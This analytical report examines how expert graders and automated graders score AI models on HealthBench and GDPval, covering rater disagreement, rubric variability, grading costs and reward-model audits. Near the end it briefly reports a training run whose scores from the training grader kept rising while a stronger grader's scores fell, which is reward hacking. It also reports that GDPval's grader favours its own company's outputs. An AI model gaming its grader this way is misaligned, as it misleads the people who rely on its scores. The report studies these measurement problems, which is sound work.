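Disagreements on individual criteria cancel out only if they are independent. A physician who finds a reply careless may mark it down on several criteria, and then the disagreements add up. In Yang and colleagues' legal study, attorneys' rubric scores recovered the intended order less reliably than their preferences did, which is a reason not to expect much cancellation.

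### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas scored each judgment as 1 for met and 0 for not met. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these scores and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either.

A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks only about 7 percentage points more cases as met. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. An auditor who screened out harsh or lenient graders would therefore barely reduce disagreement.

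Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole residual as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from individual physicians judging inconsistently. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes ordinary differences between replies. If half of all replies told a patient to call an ambulance and every physician marked each one correctly, the residual would be large even though the physicians never disagreed.

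The split rate allows a rough estimate of the residual's two parts. Physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, so the variance within cases is half that, 0.1125, out of a total of 0.1807. After subtracting the physicians' general strictness, disagreement over particular cases accounts for about 60% of the total variance. The rest of the residual, about 22% of the total, comes from differences between replies that the physicians agree on. Most of the residual is therefore disagreement, but counting all 81.8% as disagreement overstates it by more than a third.

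The 15.8% also affects the agreement corrected for chance. Physicians mark some criteria as met far more often than others, so a guesser who knew the rate for each criterion would do better than one who knew only the overall 77%. Allowing for this raises chance agreement to about 70% and lowers $\kappa$ from 0.36 to roughly 0.26. The lower figure better reflects whether physicians can tell the replies that meet a given criterion from those that don't, which is what an auditor needs to know.

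Better criteria might not reduce the disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed whether physicians disagreed, rather than which answer they gave, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but few cause much more disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more over criteria worded in terms of what a good reply ought to do, but this wording explained about 1% of the variation. The researchers also compared 300 pairs of medical specialties and found no reliable difference within any pair.

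It was also hard to predict which cases would split the physicians. A predictor based on features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictors based on numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. An auditor who wants to know which judgments are contentious will probably have to pay a second physician to judge the same cases.

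#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

In a separate group process, physicians had tagged 711 conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these conversations to 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
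| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, where the odds are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Its confidence interval, 0.82 to 1.25, is consistent with a modest effect but not a large one.

A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, and also on whether a reply reflects that. But if someone asks about chest tightness during exercise without giving an age, one physician may picture a student and another a retired smoker, and they would then judge the same reassuring reply differently.

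Filling the gaps in conversations could reduce disagreement by almost a third. If the conversations with missing information had the same split rate as those without uncertainty, the rate for all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%. According to the paper, the reduction would be modest because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation, but that percentage understates the possible gain.

It might not fall that far, because the comparison doesn't hold the criteria constant. A conversation with missing details may have criteria about asking for them, and those could be harder to judge. The result may also apply to only one kind of conversation. The 19.2% average is exactly the rate Borgohain and Mariathas report for hedging, so the tags probably cover only that group. Filling in every gap would also defeat part of HealthBench's purpose, which is to test whether a model notices that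 something is missing. An auditor could keep such conversations but report agreement on them separately.

#### Borderline replies

Physicians also disagreed more about borderline replies than about clearly good ones. When nearly all judgments of a reply were "met", they disagreed in 1.9% of cases, compared with 38.5% when fewer than half were. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because there can be little disagreement when nearly all judgments are the same. The effect remained in a check that left out the judgment in question, but it was small.

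Agreement between experts can also depend on which model wrote the replies. For *ClinConsensus*, groups of 90 and 45 physicians separately applied the same rubrics to replies from 23 model runs. The first group were mostly residents and the second mostly attending physicians, so the groups also differed in seniority. Macro F1, the measure of agreement, fell below 0.6 on about 6% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An agreement figure from one set of models may therefore not hold for another.

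#### What two judgments per case cannot show

Only two physicians graded 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so nearly every disagreement was one against one, with no majority to show which physician's judgment was unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in an individual physician's judgments.

Experts' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments could explain a large part of the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when the case involved atypia, a borderline finding. From this they suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but that is a guess based on a very different task.

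Paying for more judgments helps an auditor if physicians disagree because each is inconsistent, since averaging brings the result closer to what they would say on reflection. If they disagree because they hold different views, for example about how much risk to tolerate, a larger panel only establishes which view is more common. A cheap way to tell which is happening would be to have each physician judge 50 cases twice, some weeks apart.

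HealthBench's physicians do not seem to disagree more than physicians usually do. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time. In a large field trial, agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression was 0.28 after correcting for chance.

### Would two physicians write the same rubric?

HealthBench measures agreement only between physicians applying existing criteria. Each conversation has one rubric, so the data can't show whether a second physician would have listed the same criteria or given them the same points. The published agreement figures also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians had already approved, and not the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

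Disagreement over rubrics can change a result even when physicians agree on every verdict. In the earlier example of the man whose father has chest pain, a second reply added advice to sit down and rest, and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.56. Another physician might leave out what to do while waiting, give 5 points for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 10 for the false reassurance. Both replies would then score

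$$\frac{10 + 3 - 10}{18} = 0.17$$

One rubric gives the second reply a much higher score than the first, and the other scores them equally. HealthBench's 77.5% agreement figure would not reflect this difference, because both physicians would mark each criterion the same way.

GDPval's published agreement rate of 70.8% is affected by disagreement about which qualities matter most. If one accountant cares most about a correct total and another about a clear layout, they may choose different spreadsheets, which lowers the rate. HealthBench's graders didn't have this additional source of disagreement, so the two benchmarks' agreement figures aren't directly comparable.

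Studies in which experts separately write rubrics for the same task are hard to find. In the closest studies, a second expert reviews a finished rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), a finance and law benchmark with points from −10 to 10 as in HealthBench, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. This is reassuring about the criteria in the rubrics. But a reviewer who accepts all 11 criteria in a rubric might still have written several different ones, and approving a criterion takes less effort than noticing that one is missing.

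*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses a more demanding review for its clinical tasks. A second clinician checks each rubric's weights and looks for missing criteria. According to the paper, this turns one expert's opinion into the consensus of a specialty, but agreement between two clinicians is weak evidence of such a consensus, especially when the second starts from the first's draft.

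There is better evidence on how far experts agree about weights. *TN-Eval* (2025) had five experts rate the importance of each item in a therapy note on a five-level scale from optional to mandatory. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68 by Fleiss' kappa, well above the figures for judging replies or deliverables. However, the experts worked from a fixed list of items, and therapy notes follow a standard format that clinicians learn in training. A reply to a frightened patient has no such format, so physicians may agree less on whether a criterion deserves 10 points or 3.

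Experiments with language models suggest how much the choice of rubric could matter. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each programming task from the same instructions. The three sets were similar in length, averaging 10.4 to 10.5 criteria per rubric. The researchers had 400 pieces of code graded five times with each rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores varied by 0.02 between repeated gradings with the same rubric and by 0.08 between rubrics, so repeating the grading with one rubric would have made the scores seem more precise than they were.

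Models diverged much further when each wrote its own rubric. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports an average correlation of only about 0.24 between the scores of these model evaluators, rising to about 0.62 when they shared a standard structure. The paper concludes that most of the agreement between evaluators in published work comes from the shared rubric. That is a strong claim to base on language models, and two physicians with similar training probably have more in common than two models that each invent their own criteria. Still, the same concern applies to HealthBench, where everyone who judged a case was given the same criterion.

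Who writes a rubric can also affect how well people judge with it. In *RubricBench* (2026), human evaluators chose the better of two responses with 92.0% accuracy when they used rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% with rubrics from a Gemini model. The gap is likely to be much smaller between rubrics written by two qualified physicians. To measure it, OpenAI could have pairs of physicians separately write rubrics for the same 100 conversations, have other physicians grade the same replies with both rubrics, and count how often the better-scoring reply changes.

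## What each design costs and how far automated graders replace experts

Experts often disagree, so a benchmark needs several judgments of the same work, which adds to its cost. HealthBench's rubrics are mostly a one-time expense because an automated grader can apply them to any later reply, whereas OpenAI has to buy new GDPval comparisons for every model it tests.

If a method costs $F$ to set up and $c$ for each model tested, then after $n$ models the average cost per model is

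$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

With a rubric, $F$ covers the cost of the experts and $c$ covers only the automated grader, so the average cost per model keeps falling as people test more models. With expert comparisons, the average can never fall below the cost of one full round of expert grading.

### Grading one model in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, which is worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Evaluating a model takes nine comparisons on each of the 220 gold tasks, or 1,980 in total. At that rate, the grading would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

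| | Comparisons | Expert hours | Cost at median wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, gold subset | 1,980 | 3,597 | $170,280 |
| The seven launch models, gold subset | 13,860 | 25,179 | $1.19 million |
| One model, all 1,320 tasks | 11,880 | 21,582 | $1.02 million |
| One model, one comparison per gold task | 220 | 400 | $18,920 |

Almost all the cost of testing a model is expert time. By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, so its 660 deliverables cost around $500. Even making the human deliverables was cheaper than grading. At $361 each, all 220 cost about $79,000, less than half the price of grading one model. (Another table in the paper puts the average gold task at $398, without explaining the difference.)

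The $170,000 estimate may be too low, because it values an expert's time at about $47 an hour. GDPval recruited experienced people, whose former employers include Goldman Sachs and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. GDPval says that median wages probably understate what such people cost. At $100 an hour, grading one model would cost $360,000. Neither figure includes recruiting and training the graders.

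The estimate may also be too high, because repeat gradings go faster. If 60 of the 109 minutes go to reviewing the request, the reference files and the human deliverable, an expert who grades all three of a model's attempts at a task would need 109 minutes for the first and 49 for each of the others. The total for the model would then fall to about 2,300 hours and $108,000. Experts also sometimes ranked more than two deliverables at once, so one sitting could yield several comparisons. The true cost could plausibly be between $100,000 and $400,000.

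Nine comparisons per task cost $151,000 more than one per task would. The extra comparisons could add very little precision, depending on how often verdicts on the same task agree. The money could be better spent on new tasks. One new human deliverable and one comparison cost about $447, plus the cost of writing and reviewing the task, while nine comparisons on an existing task cost $774.

The time experts need for checking also limits what a business can save by using a model. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, says that models can do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but adds that this leaves out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the time for a professional who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the task over if it isn't good enough. For GPT-5, it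 is

$$M + R + (1-w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $w$ the share of deliverables good enough to use, and $H$ the time the task takes a person. That is only 1.12 times as fast as the person's 404 minutes. Even a model whose work was always good enough would be just 3.6 times as fast, as long as someone spent 109 minutes checking each deliverable.

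### What is known about HealthBench's costs

OpenAI does not appear to have published what it paid HealthBench's physicians or how many hours they worked. Neither figure appears in Borgohain and Mariathas's detailed analysis of the physicians' labels or in Inspect Evals.

In GDPval, nine comparisons at 109 minutes each take about 16 hours of expert time per task. If an automated grader could apply a rubric reliably, a rubric that took less than 16 hours to write and review would save expert time from the first model onward. A physician is very unlikely to spend that long on 11 criteria for a conversation.

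The cost of writing a rubric can recur, though, because clinical guidelines change and a benchmark can stop distinguishing between models as they improve. OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with new conversations and new rubrics, less than a year after the original.

HealthBench's physician labels are a one-time cost. The 60,896 judgments cover a fixed set of replies, so anyone can test a new automated grader against them without hiring a physician. Inspect Evals includes a version of HealthBench for such tests. OpenAI has also released GDPval's tasks, human deliverables and rubrics, but its descriptions of the release do not mention the experts' verdicts, which a similar test would need.

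Published prices for machine grading are also hard to find, and Inspect Evals doesn't give a dollar cost for its HealthBench runs. In those runs, 250 conversations took about an hour, including the time the tested model needed to reply. All 5,000 would take about 20 hours at that pace, or less with more requests in parallel, and would need 50,000 to 100,000 calls to the grader (10 to 20 per conversation).

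The closest cost figure for GDPval comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. Running GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, cost $1.92 per task on average, but *Joules-to-GDP* doesn't report the cost of grading.

### Two graders and their experts

OpenAI checked an automated grader against experts for each benchmark. The HealthBench grader is GPT-4.1, which judges one criterion at a time. The GDPval grader is a GPT-5-based model that OpenAI trained to compare deliverables as experts do.

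| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's published agreement with experts | Macro F1 of 0.709 | 65.7% |
| Experts' agreement with each other | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 70.8% |
| Grader's agreement, corrected for chance | About 0.42 | About 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Experts' agreement, corrected for chance | About 0.36 | About 0.30 to 0.39 |

The corrected values are calculated from the published figures. They use the same assumptions as before about how often experts give each verdict, and assume that the graders give each verdict equally often. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician would. This is plausible even if GPT-4.1 has less medical judgment than a doctor, because a grader that reliably gives the typical verdict can match individual physicians better than they match each other.

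Like the physicians' agreement figures, this result covers only the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 may be worse at applying the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of HealthBench's score.

GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which is clearly weak evidence that it can recognise good work, because a rule that always picked the human deliverable would have done about as well. Across the five launch models with published rates, the human deliverable won 67% of comparisons on average, so this rule would agree with the experts at least 67% of the time, though the grader's figure may cover a slightly different set of models. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the agreement between experts, which makes it look like a closer substitute for them than this evidence supports.

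A grader could also score higher than 70.8%. One that always gave the middle of the experts' three verdicts would disagree with them half as often as they disagree with each other, and so would agree 85% of the time. No real grader could know the experts' verdicts in advance, but the gap between 65.7% and the best achievable score is probably larger than five points.

### Judging one criterion or a whole deliverable

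The difference between the graders probably comes more from the task than from the models. GPT-4.1, like HealthBench's physicians, grades with a rubric that already specifies what matters. To check whether a reply tells a man to call an ambulance, the model only has to find the relevant sentence and decide whether it is clear enough.

GDPval's grader has to open two sets of files, find what is wrong or missing in each, and decide how much each fault matters. One spreadsheet may have a better layout while the other has the correct total. An expert's rubric can help, but the grader still has to give a single overall verdict.

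Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a grader can also choose between two responses by judging each one criterion at a time and comparing their total points. An error on one criterion changes only part of a total, whereas an error in a direct comparison reverses the result.

How narrow a criterion is depends on its wording, however. One GDPval task asks an auditor to choose a sample from a spreadsheet of financial crime metrics. EvalScope's *GDPval*, documentation for a toolkit that tests language models, includes the task's rubric. One criterion gives 2 points if the deliverable is an Excel workbook named "Sample", which a short script could check. Another gives 5 points for "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable", which requires much of the broad judgment that a rubric is supposed to avoid.

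GDPval's files also cause grading problems that a text conversation doesn't. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 gold tasks because their grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the excluded tasks were for software developers, leaving two of that occupation's five. Some human deliverables also used fonts that the grader's system lacked, so they looked different there than on their authors' computers. OpenAI's models used the same software packages as the grader, which may have given their documents an unfair advantage in appearance.

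### Random errors and self-preference

A grader that makes mistakes in both directions doesn't leave an average unchanged. If it reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the correct verdicts at random, a true success rate $p$ becomes

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

which is always closer to 50%. Weak models look better than they are, and strong models look worse.

Inspect Evals' results on HealthBench fit this pattern. Its default grader is GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.1. Three models had error rates of 8%, 12% and 8% on the consensus criteria in OpenAI's results, but 20%, 22% and 19% with GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini reversed about 14% of GPT-4.1's verdicts at random, the formula would give almost exactly these rates. On the full benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.22 and o3's fell from 0.60 to 0.51. These differences may also have other causes, because most of the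 runs used only 250 conversations and one of the models had since been updated.

Inspect Evals also tested three small graders against the physicians' labels and found no statistically significant difference in how well they agreed with the physicians. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on which company made the grader. But two graders with similar agreement can still give the same model different scores, so anyone comparing two models should use the same grader for both.

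GDPval's grader also shows self-preference, a tendency to favour a model's own writing over equally good work by others. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models, and they link this to earlier research showing that models often favour their own responses. The greater difficulty of judging strong models' work can't fully explain the gap, because the grader came closest to matching how often experts agree with each other on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best results of all.

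An independent run suggests the same thing. Inspect Evals had GPT-5 do the gold tasks at a low reasoning setting and sent the deliverables to OpenAI's automated grader, which gave them an average score of 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. OpenAI's official leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 34.6% for that setting, counting wins and ties. Inspect Evals used somewhat different tools, so its deliverables may have been better.

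The gap could also come from random grading errors rather than self-preference. A grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time reverses about a third of their verdicts. If it did so at random, a true rate of 34.6% would come out as 45%, close to the 47.3% that Inspect Evals got. The overall agreement rate can't separate the two explanations, but OpenAI could do so by publishing how often the grader wrongly favours the model and how often it wrongly favours the human.

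OpenAI didn't say who did the grading for its 2026 results, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If a grader reversed a third of the verdicts at random, even a perfect model would score no higher than about 67%. So GPT-5.5's 84.9% must have come from experts, a much better grader, or a grader biased towards the model.

### OpenAI's public grader has closed

OpenAI originally let anyone submit deliverables for the gold tasks and have its grader score them for free. In its announcement, OpenAI called the grader "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and said it did not use the grader to replace them. The grader was also sometimes slow, and one of the 220 tasks in Inspect Evals' run failed because a request did not finish within an hour.

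OpenAI has stopped accepting requests to its grading service, according to EvalScope, which directs users to the public rubrics and human deliverables so that they can arrange their own grading. Patwardhan and colleagues still advertised the service on their poster for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, so it probably closed during 2026.

Outsiders can therefore no longer check the 65.7% or use the same grader on new models. Building a similar grader will also become harder after 11 December 2026, when OpenAI will remove the original version of GPT-5 from its API, according to its *Deprecations* list. GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses, is not on the list.

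### GDPval with other graders

Researchers who want to rerun GDPval now have to supply their own grader. Zeinali and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They gave it the task, the rubric, the source files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from an AI system and one from an expert, and it chose one or called a tie. They converted the files to text and page images and balanced the order of the deliverables.

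Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also graded the same comparisons. Depending on the pair, two of the three graders gave the same verdict on 72.3% to 77.2% of them. All three models were given the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that any of them was right.

In a separate test, human experts judged 32 randomly selected comparisons and agreed with Gemini on 23 of them (71.9%), counting wins and ties as one category. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, because GLM 5.2, whose work they were judging, won or tied a little over half of its comparisons. Gemini did better than that, but with only 32 comparisons, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. That range is too wide to show whether Gemini was better or worse than OpenAI's grader.

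Zeinali and colleagues also had GLM 5.2 do every task more than once. Again counting wins and ties together, Gemini gave two GLM 5.2 deliverables for the same task the same result 77.7% of the time, and two graders judging the same deliverable agreed 72.8% to 79.2% of the time. So replacing the grader changed the result about as often as replacing the deliverable. A win on a single task therefore means little, although an average over 220 tasks is more stable.

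The choice of grader may also favour one of the models. One of the paper's main findings is that Gemma 4 31B produced about 2.5 times as much net value per unit of energy as GLM 5.2. Gemini's verdicts determine how much of Gemma's work counts as valuable, and both are Google models. The checks on Gemini used only GLM 5.2's deliverables, so they would not reveal a preference for Google's models. Repeating the comparison with the other two graders on Gemma's deliverables would be an easy way to test for one.

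Even so, cheap automated grading let Zeinali and colleagues run evaluations that few researchers could afford with human graders. They tested nine combinations of model and hardware on the 220 tasks, which took 1,980 comparisons, as many as OpenAI buys to test a single model. They then repeated the evaluation against deliverables from experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat these about half as often as it matched or beat the work of experts without AI.

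### Small models as criterion graders

Cost matters even more when a developer uses rubric scores to train a model, because each training step requires verdicts on many new replies. For example, grading eight replies to each of 1,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question, takes 60,000 verdicts. Xie and colleagues studied whether very small models could give these verdicts.

Their best method gives the small model the question, the response and one criterion, then uses a simple classifier to turn the model's internal activations into a probability that the response meets the criterion. On a set of science questions, this method reached a macro F1 of 0.835 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When prompted to write verdicts instead, the same model scored 0.443 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609.

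Xie and colleagues then used the small grader's scores to train another model, raising its average rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter grader instead raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much grading time.

The 0.835 is not comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709 on HealthBench. GPT-4.1's score measures agreement with physicians, while Xie and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4o, which also labeled the classifier's training data. A single model is likely to be more consistent than a group of physicians, and so easier to imitate.

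A human check on a second, general dataset gives some idea of the difference. People agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria, weighted by importance, and the small grader agreed with it on 87.5%. If the two kinds of disagreement were independent, the small grader would agree with people on about

$$0.909 \times 0.875 + 0.091 \times 0.125 \approx 81\%$$

of criteria. People and GPT-4o disagreed mostly about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. That is a warning for medicine, since completeness is HealthBench's largest category of criteria.

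Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by training a small grader on physicians' judgments instead of GPT-4o's. HealthBench has 60,896 labels, about four times as many as Xie and colleagues used to train their science grader. But the labels cover only 34 criteria, so a grader trained on them might not learn to apply other criteria.

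## Choosing an instrument to audit a reward model

An auditor could adapt either benchmark's method to test a reward model. Both methods need prompts, several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model's score for each output. An audit based on HealthBench would compare those scores with scores from expert-written rubrics, while one based on GDPval would compare them with experts' choices between outputs.

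### An audit with rubrics

The auditor starts with prompts for which physicians have already written rubrics, and collects several responses to each. For example, the auditor might collect four replies to a woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A physician or an automated grader scores each response against the rubric, and the auditor checks whether the reward model ranks the responses in the same order.

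| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 8 | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Asks which tablets she takes | 4 | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Rubric score | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Reward model's score | | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

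The four replies make six pairs. The reward model orders four of those pairs as the rubric does, but it scores B below both C and D. B contains the warning and is hard to read, so the reward model may give too little weight to warnings or too much to plain language.

More prompts can separate these explanations. For two responses to the same prompt, the auditor fits

$$r(R_1) - r(R_2) \approx \sum_k \beta_k\,(m_{1k} - m_{2k})$$

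where $m_{1k}$ is 1 if the first response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $\beta_k$ is the amount by which the reward model's score rises when a response meets it. A $\beta_k$ near zero for warnings would mean that the reward model ignores them. Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, so the auditor has to group similar ones, such as all criteria that call for a warning. Very broad groups could hide a fault. The coefficient for accuracy as a whole might look normal even if the reward model overlooked every drug interaction.

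Responses that contain a warning also tend to differ in other ways, such as length. To isolate the warning's effect, the auditor can add one sentence with the warning to reply C and score it again. If the score stays at 1.1, the warning has no effect on it. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) used minimal edits of this kind to compare rubrics, and the same technique would work on a reward model.

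A criterion is informative only when the responses differ on it. In Yang and colleagues' legal study, about three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons between two quality levels were ties. An auditor should therefore choose responses that differ on the criteria of most interest, or edit them so that they do.

### An audit with comparisons

For the other audit, an expert reads two unlabelled outputs for the same prompt, picks the better one and writes down why. The auditor counts how often the reward model gave the expert's choice the higher score. Suppose an accountant compares six pairs of budget spreadsheets:

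| Pair | Accountant's reason for the choice | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other one left out an invoice | Yes |
| 2 | The other one counted a refund twice | No |
| 3 | The other one had no summary sheet, which the client wanted | Yes |
| 4 | Its totals update when a figure changes | No |
| 5 | Its layout is clearer | Yes |
| 6 | The other one was in the wrong file format | Yes |

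The reward model agrees with the accountant on four of the six pairs, or 67%. The accountant's reasons show that calculations decided three of the pairs. The reward model agrees on only one of those, but on all three of the others. Six pairs are far too few to establish that the reward model overlooks wrong figures, but sorting several hundred pairs by the accountant's reasons would show whether it does.

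As with raw HealthBench scores, some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for longer outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RIGHTDIFF* that training a reward model only to pick the right winner encourages such shortcuts. To check for this, the auditor can measure agreement separately for pairs in which the expert chose the longer output and pairs in which the expert chose the shorter one. Agreement of 80% in the first group and 45% in the second would be a clear warning.

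### The best accuracy a reward model could reach

An accuracy of 67% is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect reward model would score. Experts disagree with each other, so no reward model can match all of them. But except in an extreme case, the ceiling is higher than the experts' agreement rate, so a reward model can match an expert more often than another expert does.

This calculation assumes that experts judge independently and always choose one of the two outputs. It also assumes that they come from one pool and that the reward model has no information about which of them will judge. For a given pair, $q$ is the share of the pool that prefers the more popular output, so $q$ is at least one half. A reward model does best by picking that output, which matches a randomly chosen expert with probability $q$. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$.

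Now let $u = 2q - 1$, which is 0 when the pool splits evenly and 1 when it is unanimous. Averaged over all the pairs, the agreement rate $a$ and the best possible accuracy are

$$a = \frac{1 + E[u^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + E[u]}{2}$$

Because $u$ is never above 1, the average of $u$ is at least the average of $u^2$, which equals $2a - 1$. It is also at most the square root of that average. Therefore

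$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If experts agree 71% of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 71% and 82%.

A reward model can predict an individual expert's choice on at most 71% of pairs if the experts are unanimous on 42% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, because no prediction can beat chance on an even split. The limit is 82% if the experts split 82 to 18 on every pair. Real pairs will range from clear cases to close calls, so the limit will fall between 71% and 82%. A reward model that scored 75% would predict experts better than a typical expert does.

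A third expert per pair would not narrow the range, because how often three experts all agree depends on the same average of $u^2$. A fourth would help in principle, but four experts would all agree on 49% of pairs in the first case and 46% in the second, and an auditor would need more than a thousand pairs to distinguish the two cases.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. They built 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks and measured how often various models picked the right one. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 86.9% of the pairs. Two people judged a small sample double-blind and agreed 83.9% of the time, excluding ties. At that agreement rate the formula gives an upper limit of 91%, so the model scored above the agreement rate but below the limit. This is weak support, because the sample is small enough that the agreement rate has a margin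 of error of at least 6 points. Huang and colleagues also discarded pairs when a human check contradicted the label, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

The formula applies only roughly to GDPval, whose 71% figure gives half credit for ties. It also gives the limit for matching a single expert. If three experts vote on each pair and the pool of experts always splits 82 to 18, the majority will choose the more popular output 92% of the time, so a reward model could reach 92% accuracy. This accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts experts' choices, even when the experts are wrong. If most cardiologists share a mistaken habit, the reward model with the highest possible accuracy will favor outputs that reflect it.

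An auditor can use the range to interpret a reward model's score. When experts agree with each other 71% of the time, a reward model that scores 65% is 15 points better than guessing, and the largest possible gain over guessing is 21 to 32 points. The model has therefore learned between about half and 70% of what it could have.

### How many pairs, and at what price

For an accuracy of $p$ and a 95% margin of error of $d$, the auditor needs

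$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs. With an accuracy near 70% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this comes to 896, or about 900. At GDPval's $86 per comparison, 900 pairs would cost $77,400 and take experts about 1,600 hours. Having a second expert judge 200 of the pairs would add $17,200 and give the agreement rate to within about 6 points, which the auditor needs to calculate the ceiling.

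Comparing written answers is much cheaper than comparing folders of files. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, so 900 comparisons would take about 29 hours. The researchers valued most of the attorneys' time at $125 an hour, but used $1,000 an hour for attorneys at large firms. The 900 comparisons would cost $3,600 at the lower rate and $29,000 at the higher one. A new audit would probably take longer per comparison, because each attorney in the study compared the same three outputs in three pairs and had often already read one or both outputs in a pair. Even if first readings took five times as long, most audits of text would still cost less than an audit of GDPval's deliverables.

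The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Drawing 900 pairs from GDPval's 220 public tasks would mean about four per task, so the real margin would be wider than 3 points. The margin would also be wider than the formula gives for a rubric audit that takes six pairs from four responses to one prompt.

Looking for specific faults requires even more pairs. If 100 of the 900 pairs depend on a calculation, the accuracy on those 100 has a margin of error of 9 points. An auditor who especially cares about wrong figures should include more such pairs from the start, then reweight the overall result.

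### Outputs from later in training

If a developer updates a reward model but keeps the same test outputs, the auditor can reuse both the rubrics and the expert comparisons. When training changes the outputs, the auditor can reuse only the rubrics without more expert time. This is the strongest practical argument for rubrics, but it depends on a grader that remains accurate as the outputs change. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout* by training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The reward was the share of a rubric's points that GPT-4o mini awarded. Every 20 steps, the researchers also had GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to HealthBench Hard, which was not used in training. Both graders' scores rose until around step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. GPT-4o mini's kept rising, eventually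 to 72%.

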